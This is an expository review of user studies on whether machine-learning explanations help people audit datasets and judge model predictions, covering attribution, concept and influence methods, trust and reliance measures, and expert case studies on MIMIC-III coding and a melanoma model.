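# User studies of whether model explanations help people check a dataset and trust predictions

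## What the studies test and the terms they use

Developers train a machine-learning model on past cases whose outcomes they know (the training data). An algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit those outcomes, and developers then use the model to predict the outcomes of new cases. Many of the best-performing models are too complicated for anyone to tell from their inner workings why they made a particular prediction. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make up for this by giving people explanations. An explanation is information about why a model made a prediction, how it behaves in general, or what data it learned from. Anyone with a reason to judge a model is a stakeholder, including its developer, a doctor who uses it, an auditor, and someone whose loan or treatment depends on it.

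In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a 1990s medical project that shows what people hope to get from explanations. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. One model consisted of rules that a person could read, and according to those rules, asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. Asthma actually raises the risk. Hospitals knew this and sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they received excellent treatment. The data recorded only that these patients tended to do well. The researchers caught the error because they could compare the readable rules with an expectation, which is a belief formed beforehand about what the data contain or what the model should rely on.

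Most complex models have no readable rules, so people have to rely on explanations instead. Researchers test whether people can catch errors this way by showing explanations to doctors, medical coders, data scientists or paid volunteers. When participants say that an explanation raised their confidence, it is unclear what this shows about whether the explanation describes the model accurately, a question that recurs throughout the literature.

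### A loan model and four ways to explain it

Suppose a bank has records of 20,000 past loans. Each record has fields for the borrower's postcode, loan size, existing debts, years in the current job, stated income, and whether the borrower repaid. The bank trains a small neural network on these records to predict who will default. Income was optional on the form, and 60% of borrowers left it blank. Every record includes a postcode, and people in the same district tend to earn similar amounts, so the model uses postcode as a stand-in for income, though nobody at the bank intended it to.

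A nurse with a good salary now applies. She lives in a poor district. The model puts her chance of default at 45%, against 12% for the average applicant, and the bank turns her down. (A real American lender would probably have used something simpler. Two federal laws oblige lenders to explain credit decisions and, as Wortman Vaughan and Wallach note, the industry mostly keeps to models simple enough to serve as their own explanation.)

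A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input counted towards a prediction. LIME and SHAP are well-known methods of this kind. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing credit among the members of a team. Applied to the nurse, such a method would divide up the 33 percentage points between her 45% and the average 12%, perhaps into 35 points for postcode, 4 for existing debts, minus 3 for her years in the job and minus 3 for her stated income. A loan officer could see from this list that her prediction is above average mainly because of her postcode.

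Columns in a table have names. Pixels and the internal values of a neural network mostly do not, and this led Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, to propose a concept-based explanation, which measures how far a prediction depends on an idea that people can name. Their standard example is the dependence of the prediction "zebra" on stripes. The user supplies a set of examples of the concept and a set of random examples. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity they produce in one layer of the network, and the direction at right angles to the boundary, *v*, stands for the concept. The method then takes every input *x* of a class and computes

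S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activity for that input and h turns this activity into the model's score for the class. S(x) is positive if a small push towards the concept would raise the score. The final number is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive.

For the loan model, an auditor could collect applications from households known from other records to be poor, and test the concept "low income" against the class "default". A result of 0.92 would mean that, for 92% of the loans in that class, a push towards "low income" raises the predicted risk. The auditor would learn that the network represents something like income, although most borrowers never stated theirs, but not that it infers this from the postcode. The score also doesn't measure how strong the dependence is, because it counts only the signs. Any set of examples, even a random one, yields some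 direction *v*, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and drop a concept if its scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

A training-point ranking goes back to the data and lists the training examples estimated to have influenced a prediction most. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from a counterfactual: how would this prediction change if one training example, *z*, had been missing? Retraining the model once for every missing example would take far too long, so they estimate the answer with a formula from statistics:

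I(z, test) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on an example, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest as the model's parameters change, and H describes how sharply the average error over the training data curves. With *n* training examples, removing *z* changes the error on the test case by about −I/n. The formula assumes that the error has a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks. For a simple model trained on handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining, and Koh and Liang argue that they remain useful when the assumption fails.

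The nurse's list would probably start with defaulted loans from her district. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains that a positive score means the model would be less confident in its prediction without that example. The officer would have to notice for himself that the people on the list have nothing in common with the nurse except where they live.

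A data-centric explanation describes the training data rather than individual predictions. It covers where the data came from, whom they cover and what is wrong with them. *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) presents one designed for ordinary users, with questions and answers under five headings (collection, demographics, recommended usage, potential issues and general information). The bank's version might state that the records come from branch customers over eight years and, under potential issues, that 60% of them lack an income. A careful reader could suspect from this that the model had found a substitute for income, but the text would not confirm it or identify the substitute. *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction more generally, between insight into how a model makes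 decisions and insight into the process that produced the model.

### Three questions that studies run together

When a developer shows the loan officer one of these explanations and asks whether he is satisfied, the officer may be judging whether the dataset matches what he expected, whether the prediction deserves trust, or whether the explanation is faithful. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the prediction depended on.

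In the nurse's case, the dataset fails the officer's expectation that nearly every record has an income. The prediction does not deserve trust, since a well-paid nurse with modest debts will very likely repay. The attribution that put postcode first is still faithful, so it is a good explanation even though the prediction is bad. An officer who trusted the model less after seeing it would have read it correctly.

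Her neighbour, who has heavy debts and will default, also applies. The model predicts the default, mostly because of his postcode. The data is the same as before and the attribution again ranks postcode first, but this time the prediction is right. Whether it deserves trust is arguable. The bank would do well to follow it, but the same reasoning would give the wrong answer for another solvent applicant from the same street.

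Now suppose the bank replaces the attribution with a program that writes a sentence explaining each refusal, trained on letters in which loan officers explained their own decisions. The nurse's file now includes the sentence "Income is low in relation to the amount requested." The loan officer trusts the model more because this is what an officer would write, but the sentence gives a false account of why the model refused the loan. Neither the data nor the prediction has improved. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use text generators like this as their example of explanations that are built to convince and aren't guaranteed to be true.

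Conversely, fixing the dataset may not change the answers to the other two questions. If the bank filled in every missing income, the data would match the officer's expectation. The retrained model might still rely on postcode, though, and the letter-writing program would still produce the same sentences.

### Trust, reliance, plausibility and faithfulness

Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on a model's predictions. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, follow Lee and See's older definition from automation research, in which trust is an attitude people have when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Researchers can't observe an attitude, so they usually ask people to rate their trust. One widely known questionnaire has twelve items, and researchers add up or average the answers.

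Reliance is whether a person follows a prediction or overrules it. When the prediction is a number, researchers can measure how far a person's estimate moves towards it. An officer who first puts the nurse's risk at 5%, sees the model's 45% and settles on 25% has moved half of the way. A person can trust a model without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it, because workload, self-confidence and the stakes of the task also affect behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. They also show that papers use the terms loosely. One study of fake hotel reviews defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction, while a study of university admissions measured it with a survey scale, so their findings about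 "trust" are about different things. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) found that researchers still usually measure trust with ratings, and that ratings and behaviour disagreed in several studies.

Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, so more reliance is not always better. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that the rate of agreement with the model doesn't show whether reliance is appropriate. For example, two officers might each see 100 predictions, 25 of them wrong, and each agree with the model 75% of the time. If one overrules 20 wrong predictions and 5 right ones, that officer makes 90 correct decisions. If the other overrules 5 wrong predictions and 20 right ones, that officer makes only 60. For this reason, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separately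 counts how often people follow correct advice, override correct advice, follow wrong advice and override wrong advice.

Trust and reliance concern the person's relation to the model, while plausibility and faithfulness are properties of the explanation. Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg found papers that call faithfulness fidelity, descriptive accuracy or accountability, and some that call a faithful explanation "trustworthy", which is easy to confuse with trust. The "validity" of an explanation also means faithfulness here.

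Researchers can test faithfulness without asking people for their opinions. In a common test called erasure, they remove the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. For the nurse, the bank could replace her postcode with that of a richer district and run the model again. If her risk drops from 45% to about 10%, the attribution passes; if it doesn't change, the attribution was wrong, even if it looked sensible. Passing for one applicant doesn't show that the method is faithful for all of them. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method is always faithful, and would rather grade how faithful each one is for particular models and inputs. They also argue that these tests should not involve human judgement, because it measures plausibility.

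These terms fit data-centric explanations poorly. Such an explanation describes the dataset, accurately or inaccurately, but not what a given prediction depended on, so an erasure test does not apply.

### Who takes part, and in what task

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels, and much of the later literature uses their terms. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and researchers check whether the diagnoses improve. This gives the strongest evidence but is the most expensive, since doctors' time is scarce. In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. In forward simulation, for example, participants see an input and an explanation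 and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a measurable stand-in for being understandable, such as how few features a model uses, and shows that a new method scores better on it. This is reasonable only if earlier studies with people have shown that the stand-in reflects how well they understand the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that a paper's claim should match the kind of evaluation behind it, a rule that papers often break.

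Most papers on explainable AI do not test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and could confirm a human evaluation in 128 of them, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "user interview" but not "user study". An earlier review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), found user studies in around 20% of papers from 2014 to 2020.

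The existing evaluations vary considerably in quality. Among the 128, Suh and colleagues found panels of two or three experts, and studies that only asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable, yes or no. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance objectively, from participants' behaviour, and 20 of those used novices. Experts mostly appear in studies with other designs.

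In a case study, a few specialists examine a dataset or a model from their own field. Some case studies test whether the experts notice where the data depart from their expectations, and others test whether they come to accept or doubt the model. A case study can prove that a discovery is possible and record the experts' reasons for a judgement. But with so few people and usually no comparison group, it cannot establish how often an explanation helps, or whether the experts would have noticed the same thing without it. Observation and interviews with data scientists show how people use explanation tools in conditions close to ordinary work, including misreadings that a rating scale would miss.

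Controlled experiments give different participants different explanations, or none, so that researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the explanation. Some vary what participants learn about the training data and ask how much they would trust the system and whether they find it fair. Others compare trust ratings with the decisions participants make with a model's help. In a third type, researchers plant a fault, such as a spurious signal, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task, like a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Because the researchers know what participants should find, they can count how many find it. Other experiments show participants explanations that the researchers know are wrong, which tests directly whether approval depends on an explanation being true.

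## Case studies in which experts compare a dataset with their expectations

After a patient leaves hospital, a medical coder reads the doctors' notes and assigns a standard code to each disease the patient had and each procedure they received. American hospitals use the codes to justify their bills to insurers, and health authorities use them to count diseases. Many researchers trying to automate this work train and test their models on MIMIC-III, a database of real patient records with the codes that human coders assigned. A model trained on these records will learn the coders' bad habits along with the good ones. An experienced coder might recognise a bad habit, but would have to read thousands of notes to find it.

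In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce how much experts have to read. Their method adds up medical codes within a hierarchy that coders know from their training, so an expert can start with broad groups of diseases and work down to single codes. Four medical coding specialists used it to audit MIMIC-III. Three language-model researchers used it to examine models, and Boggust and colleagues applied it themselves to an image classifier.

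Kim and colleagues' concept scores measure one concept at a time, such as stripes. Abstraction alignment measures how a model groups its concepts, for example whether it treats an oak and a maple as similar because both are trees.

### How the method works

Boggust and colleagues assume that two concepts are similar for a model if it is often uncertain which of them applies. To judge whether the model's groupings are sensible, they compare them with a grouping that experts have already written down. The experts' grouping is a graph in which each node is a concept and each link runs from a specific concept to a more general one, such as from "oak" to "trees". For the image classifier, they use the categories that come with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. These categories form a graph with 121 nodes on three levels.

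They then match each possible output of the model to a node. For each photograph, a program sets every node to zero and writes the model's probability for each class on the matching node. It then works up from the lowest level, adding each node's value to the node above. If the model gives a photograph a 60% chance of showing an oak, 20% a maple and 20% a pine, the node "trees" ends up with 100%. The result is a fitted abstraction graph, and three measures summarise many of these graphs at once.

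*Abstraction match* is the amount of uncertainty that disappears on moving up from a specific level h to a more general level g:

M(g, h) = (1/|D|) Σᵢ [H(values of i at level h) − H(values of i at level g)]

D is the set of inputs, i is one of them, and H is the entropy, −Σ v log v. Entropy is zero when one node has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more nodes. The table below shows this calculation for three imaginary photographs, modelled on examples in the paper. The model splits its probability 60/20/20 for each one, so someone who saw only those figures would think it equally uncertain about all three.

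| Model's probabilities | Values one level up | Entropy below | Entropy above | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oak 0.6, maple 0.2, pine 0.2 | trees 1.0 | 0.95 | 0 | 100% |
| shark 0.6, whale 0.2, dolphin 0.2 | fish 0.6, aquatic mammals 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 29% |
| elephant 0.6, mushroom 0.2, bus 0.2 | large plant-eaters and omnivores 0.6, fruit and vegetables 0.2, vehicles 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% |

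The model's uncertainty about the oak is only over the species, but its uncertainty about the elephant extends to the general kind of thing in the image, which is a more worrying mistake. The shark is harder to judge. Its score is low because the CIFAR-100 categories follow biology, which separates fish from whales. They look much the same in a small blurry photograph, and a person might confuse them too. Boggust and colleagues accept that the human graph may need changing in such cases. A low match therefore shows that the model and the graph disagree, and someone still has to decide which is wrong.

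Boggust and colleagues' own classifier was right on 67.7% of the test photographs. In nearly half of its decisions it settled on one class, or at least on one general concept, but these accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. Half of the mistakes came from photographs on which it spread its probability over four or more unrelated concepts. It did better on photographs of people, where moving up to the general concept removed 74% of its uncertainty about babies, boys, girls, men and women. The researchers suggest this might increase trust that the confusion there is harmless, although no outside participants took part in this case study.

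The scores do not show what in a photograph made the model uncertain. For an elephant that the model partly classifies as a mushroom, Boggust and colleagues suggest that it may have linked the two because both are grey. This is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require recolouring the elephant. The method also reveals little when a model is confident, because there is then hardly any entropy at either level. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge this for models that are confident and right. The limitation matters more when a model is confident for a bad reason, as when an X-ray classifier has learned to rely on the hospital's tag.

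*Concept co-confusion* looks for pairs of concepts, a and b, between which the model often divides its probability:

C(a, b) = Σᵢ H(vᵢ(a), vᵢ(b)) / Σᵢ H(0.5, 0.5)

Here vᵢ(a) is the value of node a for input i. The denominator is the highest entropy that two nodes can have when their values add up to 100%, so a 60/40 split scores 0.97 and a 90/10 split scores 0.47. A concept and its parent always score high, so the pairs worth examining are those with no close relation in the human graph.

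*Subgraph preference* compares two parts of the graph, A and B:

P(A, B) = (1/|D|) Σᵢ 1[max of vᵢ in A > max of vᵢ in B]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, so P is the share of inputs for which the strongest concept in A scores higher than the strongest in B. Suppose a language model has to complete a sentence about where the Lake Louise ski resort is. A could contain Alberta and every place inside it, and B could contain the larger places that include Alberta, such as Canada. This comparison has to use the model's original probabilities, because after the upward addition Canada would never score lower than Alberta.

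### From a model to a dataset

The same addition works without a model. The program puts a coder's labels on the graph in place of a model's probabilities, and each node's value becomes the number of labels at or below it.

For example, a note might have three codes: 427.31 (atrial fibrillation), 401 (essential hypertension) and 285 (other and unspecified anaemias). The program gives each code a count of 1 and adds it to the broader categories above that code. Atrial fibrillation counts towards cardiac dysrhythmias (427), which has 1. Atrial fibrillation and hypertension both count towards diseases of the circulatory system (390–459), which has 2. The anaemia counts towards diseases of the blood, which has 1. At the next level up, "diseases and injuries" has 3, while the other main branches (procedures, supplementary health factors, and external causes of injury and poisoning) have 0. A coder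 would quickly see that this patient had three diseases, mostly of the heart and circulation, and no recorded procedure.

Co-confusion has a different meaning here. A photograph in CIFAR-100 has one right answer, so a model that divides its probability between two classes is at least partly wrong, but a patient can have both hypertension and anaemia. If the two values in a pair are rescaled to add up to one, a note with both codes contributes the maximum and a note with only one contributes nothing, so the measure counts how often the codes appear together. The ICD-9 hierarchy groups diseases by kind and does not specify which should occur in the same patient, so the experts have to supply that expectation themselves.

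### The audit of MIMIC-III

ICD-9 is the ninth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. Boggust and colleagues turned it into a graph of 21,116 nodes on seven levels and applied the procedure to the MIMIC-III test set, producing one fitted graph for each of the 3,372 notes. Two of their experts, P4 and P5, had coded notes at major hospitals for decades. The other two, P6 and P7, managed the use of ICD codes at national health organisations and chose to be interviewed together. All four knew the codes well but knew little about machine learning. The interviewers showed them an interactive display of the graphs and asked them to think aloud as they looked for places where the data agreed or disagreed with what they knew.

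P4 began with the four main branches and found the mix of codes a coder would expect from a single visit: perhaps twenty disease codes, two procedures, and possibly a V code (a supplementary health factor) or an E code (an external cause of injury). P4 was also unsurprised that metabolic diseases and hypertension often appeared together, because diabetics tend to develop high blood pressure.

P4's reaction to the mix corrected a mistake in the first version of *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the same database without experts. That version listed the combination of disease codes and V codes as a misalignment. Boggust, Bang and colleagues had inferred that the two kinds should not appear on the same note from a guideline that reserves V codes for circumstances other than a disease or injury. To a working coder, the combination was routine. Checking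 the records against the written rules alone would have flagged thousands of ordinary ones as faulty.

However, P4 approved only the mix, and a dataset with a normal mix can still contain serious errors. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding Dataset* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) compared the codes with the hospital's discharge summaries and found that coders had under-used the most frequent codes by up to 35%. A graph built from the codes that are present does not show the missing ones. A note with fifteen disease codes looks about as ordinary as one with twenty, and only someone who read the text would know that five were missing.

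**Few pregnancy codes.** One level down, P5 saw many codes for cardiovascular and endocrine diseases and very few for pregnancy and childbirth. P5 thought it natural for a large hospital to see mostly common diseases. The two managers, who are responsible for coding across a whole country, worried more about using a model trained on these data in a specialist practice such as an obstetric clinic. P5 proposed collecting more records from specialist departments and using them to adapt models to each setting. P6 wanted developers to test models separately for each type of hospital.

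The concern was justified, though the hospital's size is probably not the main reason for the gap. MIMIC-III contains only intensive care patients from a single Boston hospital (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The adults, admitted between 2001 and 2012, had a median age of 65.8. Circulatory diseases make up 36.6% of their main diagnoses, and pregnancy is too rare to have its own row in the paper's table of diagnoses. Large hospitals deliver many babies, but few of the mothers need intensive care. Any remedy therefore has to address the lack of ordinary ward patients as well as the lack of patients from specialist clinics.

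It also means that someone who read the database's own description could have predicted the shortage without a graph. Such descriptions are a form of data-centric explanation. Researchers have tested in separate experiments how data-centric explanations affect users.

**Many unspecified codes.** ICD-9 often lists several specific forms of a disease and then adds a code for "other" or "unspecified" cases. The experts noticed that these codes frequently appeared together, for example "other metabolic and immunity disorders" with "other and unspecified anaemias". P5 said that having so many unspecified codes was "a no, no". Sometimes a hospital cannot tell which form a patient has, but otherwise a good coder asks the doctor. Insurers are also more likely to pay a claim that specifies the disease. The experts feared that a model trained on MIMIC-III would overuse the unspecified codes or never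 learn to distinguish the diseases those codes cover, which would lead to billing problems and misleading statistics. Boggust and colleagues suggest that developers could re-code the problematic records or give the overused codes less weight in training.

The evidence for this finding is weaker than it looks, because both examples are headings that cover specific codes as well as vague ones. Code 285.1, under "other and unspecified anaemias", is anaemia from acute bleeding, a precise diagnosis. Because values pass from codes up to their headings, a note with 285.1 raises the heading's count as much as a note with an unspecified anaemia. Anyone who judged the entries by their names would therefore overestimate the problem.

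Figures from outside the audit still suggest a real problem. In the adult data that Johnson and colleagues describe, "unspecified septicaemia" is the second most common main diagnosis, at 4.2% of admissions. This does not show that the coders were careless, since doctors treating a severe infection may not know what caused it. To find out whether they were, someone would have to compare the codes with the notes, and possibly with the doctors' memories. Re-coding is limited in the same way, because MIMIC-III is anonymised and the admissions are long past, so coders can no longer ask the doctors.

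Boggust and colleagues had already reported the frequent "other" codes in 2024, so the audit confirmed the researchers' own earlier finding. The experts added an explanation of why the frequent use of these codes matters to a hospital, and they judged it to be bad practice.

### Does the change to ICD-10 support the experts?

As outside support, Boggust and colleagues note that the World Health Organization made the codes more specific when it replaced ICD-9 with ICD-10, which suggests that others had seen the same weakness. American hospitals switched on 1 October 2015. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* reports that the number of available codes rose from just under 14,000 to about 69,000.

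The World Health Organization developed ICD-10 in 1990, according to *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*, decades before the audit. The agreement between the two therefore shows that the method can reveal a weakness specialists already knew about, not that it predicted one. This is still useful for developers who do not know about the weakness. Most of the extra detail also came from the American adaptation of ICD-10. The international version has only about 12,000 codes, fewer than the American ICD-9 it would have replaced.

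The unspecified codes may have different causes. If ICD-9 had no code for a patient's exact condition, even a perfect coder had to choose "other", and a longer list of codes would help. But P5 complained about coders who could have found a more exact code and did not, and a longer list would do little about that. *A Novel Method for Assessing Risk-Adjusted Diagnostic Coding Specificity for Depression* likewise notes that the existence of more detailed codes in ICD-10 does not mean that coders use them. ICD-10 also has unspecified codes, including one for tuberculosis of the lungs and airways. The change of system thus supports the view that ICD-9 was too coarse, but not the view that the people who coded MIMIC-III did their job badly.

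Experts also disagree about individual records. For *RuCCoD* (2025), a Russian dataset of coded diagnoses, three medical experts independently coded the same 500 records, and their agreement was low. Experts who disagree about single records may still agree about broad patterns, and hardly anyone would dispute that MIMIC-III has few births. But whether a coder should have chosen a more specific code depends on how one reads the note, so four experts may not be enough to settle it.

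The audit involved no model, so these findings don't show whether explanations of a model are faithful. The graphs are sums of labels, so they describe the labels correctly if the sums are correct. The concern that a model would copy the unspecified codes is a prediction about training. Boggust and colleagues do not report testing it by training a model on MIMIC-III and counting the unspecified codes it produced, or by repeating the training after correcting the labels.

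### Three researchers and the training data behind a language model

The second group of experts did examine models. They were a professor (P1) and a research scientist (P2) who test how specific language models' answers are, and a project manager (P3) who builds benchmarks. Describing Claude Monet as a worker, for example, is correct but unhelpful. If a model can't identify him as a painter, "artist" is a better answer than a wrong one such as "photographer". Existing tests compare a few acceptable answers on two to four levels of generality. For occupations, Boggust and colleagues used more than 1,500 concepts on nine levels, taken from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. The models were five versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all from around 2019 and very small by current standards.

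The researchers quickly found a partly correct answer that their usual tests would have counted as wrong. When asked for the occupation of a composer called Push Button, a model answered "photographer". The graph showed that all of the model's probability was on different kinds of artist, so the answer was in the right general category but too specific. P1 suggested that a model could use the graph when it answers, moving up until it reaches a concept with reasonably high probability. The paper does not test this idea.

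P2 then searched for occupations that the model confused although they had no common ancestor in the graph. Confusing "journalist" with "photographer" seemed reasonable, since many people do both jobs, but confusing "lawyer" with "painter" did not. P1 was sure that the second pairing came from the training data and expected other models trained on the same text to share it. P3 noticed that "professional" received some probability in all 4,994 occupation prompts, and suspected that the training text often used the word in other senses, such as to praise someone. P2 wanted to check whether these patterns existed in the data and, if they did, to warn the people who assemble such datasets, because P2 thought the patterns cause models to make things up.

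Boggust and colleagues report that P2 wanted to make this check, but not that anyone made it. Other explanations are possible. The prompts contain little more than a name, so if the person isn't in the training text, the model will spread its probability over common occupations. Lawyer and painter may both be among them even if the two words rarely occur together in the training text. As for "professional", these models give at least a tiny probability to every word in their vocabulary, so "some probability" on every prompt means little. The prompts also contain the phrase "by profession", which could by itself make the word more likely. Counting how often the words occur together in the training text would be a first step in choosing between these explanations. Training a model without those passages and seeing whether the pairing disappears would give stronger evidence.

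The experts' belief that the training data were to blame is therefore a hypothesis. The graph describes the model's answers accurately, since it only adds up the model's probabilities, but it doesn't show why the model gives those answers. An expert may find the training-data explanation convincing because it fits what she knows about language models, whether or not it is true of this one.

Boggust and colleagues also used subgraph preference to compare the five models on a larger scale. The older test compares only one specific answer with one general answer. On locations, BERT-large preferred the specific answer 42% of the time. When the comparison included everything below the specific answer and everything above it, the figure rose to 97%. Boggust and colleagues conclude that language models strongly prefer specific answers and that the older test failed to show this. The figures support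 that conclusion for the four BERT and RoBERTa models, which preferred the specific side in at least about 79% of cases on every task. GPT-2 did so in 52% of cases for occupations and 45% for locations. Part of the increase may also come from the sizes of the two sets, because a larger set is more likely to contain a high-probability word.

A third comparison tested the correct answer, at any level of generality, against all other answers of the right type. BERT-base ranked a correct occupation above the others less than 1% of the time, and GPT-2, the best of the five models, did so 17% of the time. These models mostly could not identify either the exact occupation or the general one, so guessing is a serious alternative to the researchers' theory about "lawyer" and "painter".

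### What the interviews could not measure

The two groups together included seven people, interviewed in six video sessions of 30 to 60 minutes, with 223 minutes recorded in total. Boggust and colleagues describe the protocol as largely exploratory and say that they did not compare their method with any other. They add that they cannot tell from the study how much the design of the display contributed, or whether people with less expertise would benefit. Expert case studies often have these limits, but the missing comparison matters a great deal here because P5 noticed the shortage of pregnancy codes in what was basically a chart of code counts, and an ordinary table of diagnoses might have shown it just as well. The interviewers had also asked for misalignments, which made the experts likely to name some.

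Boggust and colleagues propose running the method in a real audit and comparing its speed and findings with those of traditional auditing. No such study seems to have appeared by October 2026. The study would need a dataset whose errors the researchers already knew, for instance because coders had rechecked every note. Otherwise, if one group of auditors reported more problems than another, the researchers couldn't tell how many of the extra problems were false alarms like the V codes.

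## Case studies in which experts decide whether to trust a model

Unlike the coders in the MIMIC-III audit, who judged a set of records, a doctor who might use a diagnostic model has to judge the model itself. Feature attributions can help by highlighting the parts of a photograph that contributed to each diagnosis. But each attribution covers only one photograph, and a busy doctor will look at a few dozen at most, so the verdict may depend on which ones someone happened to pick.

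Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, proposed first sorting the photographs by how each attribution overlaps with an area people have marked. They tried this method in interviews with a dermatologist, who judged a melanoma model, and with a machine-learning researcher, who judged an attribution method the researcher had helped develop.

### Three scores for overlap

Let G be the set of pixels or words that a person has marked, and S the set that the attribution method has marked. The scores all run from 0 to 1:

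intersection over union (IoU) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

share of G covered = |G ∩ S| / |G|

share of S covered = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Suppose a person outlines a tractor that takes up 100 pixels, and the attribution marks 40 pixels, 36 of them on the tractor. The two sets together contain 104 pixels, so the IoU is 36/104, or about 0.35. The share of G covered is 0.36 and the share of S covered is 0.90, so nearly everything the attribution marked is on the tractor, but it missed most of the tractor. This can't be seen from the IoU alone, because an attribution that marked the whole tractor plus 186 pixels of the field around it would also have an IoU of about 0.35.

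Most attribution methods give every pixel a number, so the user has to choose a cut-off above which a pixel belongs to S. A stricter cut-off usually raises the share of S covered and lowers the other two scores. Boggust and colleagues therefore advise against comparing scores across attribution methods or cut-offs. The user also has to decide from the data what counts as a "high" score.

### How the scores sort predictions into eight patterns

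The scores distinguish four kinds of overlap, and each prediction is either correct or wrong, so there are eight patterns. The examples below come from a model that recognises everyday objects.

| Overlap | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| G and S nearly match (high IoU) | *Human aligned*: almost all of a trailer truck counts towards "trailer truck" | *Confuser*: the vehicle itself counts, but its label is "moped" and the model predicts "motor scooter" |
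| S lies mostly inside G and covers little of it | *Sufficient subset*: a tyre counts towards "tractor" | *Insufficient subset*: in a picture labelled "shopping cart", the faces of two dogs in the cart count towards "whippet" |
| S covers most of G and much else | *Context dependent*: a streetcar and its tracks count towards "streetcar" | *Context confusion*: a trailer truck and the field beside it count towards "harvester" |
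| G and S hardly overlap | *Sufficient context*: a helmet counts towards "snowmobile" | *Distractor*: a church behind a moped counts towards "church" |

Some of the wrong predictions are barely mistakes. A moped looks much like a motor scooter, and the last picture does contain a church. In such cases the pattern draws attention to a poor label.

Boggust and colleagues found all eight patterns with several attribution methods, in both images and text. This is not very surprising, because the eight patterns cover most of the ways two sets can overlap, and a large dataset will probably contain some of each. The number of predictions in each pattern is more informative about a particular model.

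G usually marks where an object is, which may differ from what a person looks at to recognise it. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a hockey puck, which in a photograph looks like any round black object until one notices the ice rink.

The procedure also works in reverse, without existing annotations. A user marks any part of a photograph, and a program lists the classes whose attributions match that part best. In a picture labelled "otterhound", Boggust and colleagues marked a person's hat and got "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". Marking the person's hand gave "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", so the model may have learned to associate these objects with hands. No outside expert took part in these trials.

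### A dermatologist judges a melanoma model

For the first interview, Boggust and colleagues trained a neural network on photographs from the ISIC Archive, a public collection of skin images. After only four passes through the training data, the network reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, the average of its accuracy on malignant and on benign lesions. G was the outline of the lesion supplied with the dataset. S was the five regions that contributed most to the prediction according to LIME, which divides a photograph into regions and estimates how much each one contributes.

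The researchers and the dermatologist then spent 30 minutes looking at the sorted photographs. The researchers showed examples of each pattern and asked open questions, such as how the dermatologist now felt about the model. The dermatologist chose what to look into further.

The dermatologist first saw cancers that the model had classified correctly, with the highlighting on the lesion, and said, "Obviously it does a pretty good job." But the method had selected these photographs because the model was right and the highlighting was where a doctor would look. A much worse model would also have had some results like these, so the dermatologist's early approval is weak evidence that the model works well.

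In the context-dependent photographs, LIME highlighted the lesion and some of the skin around it. The dermatologist found this interesting, although it could have been a reason to distrust the model. Cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge of the pigment, and the dermatologist suggested that the model might have detected "really subtle changes that we are not picking up".

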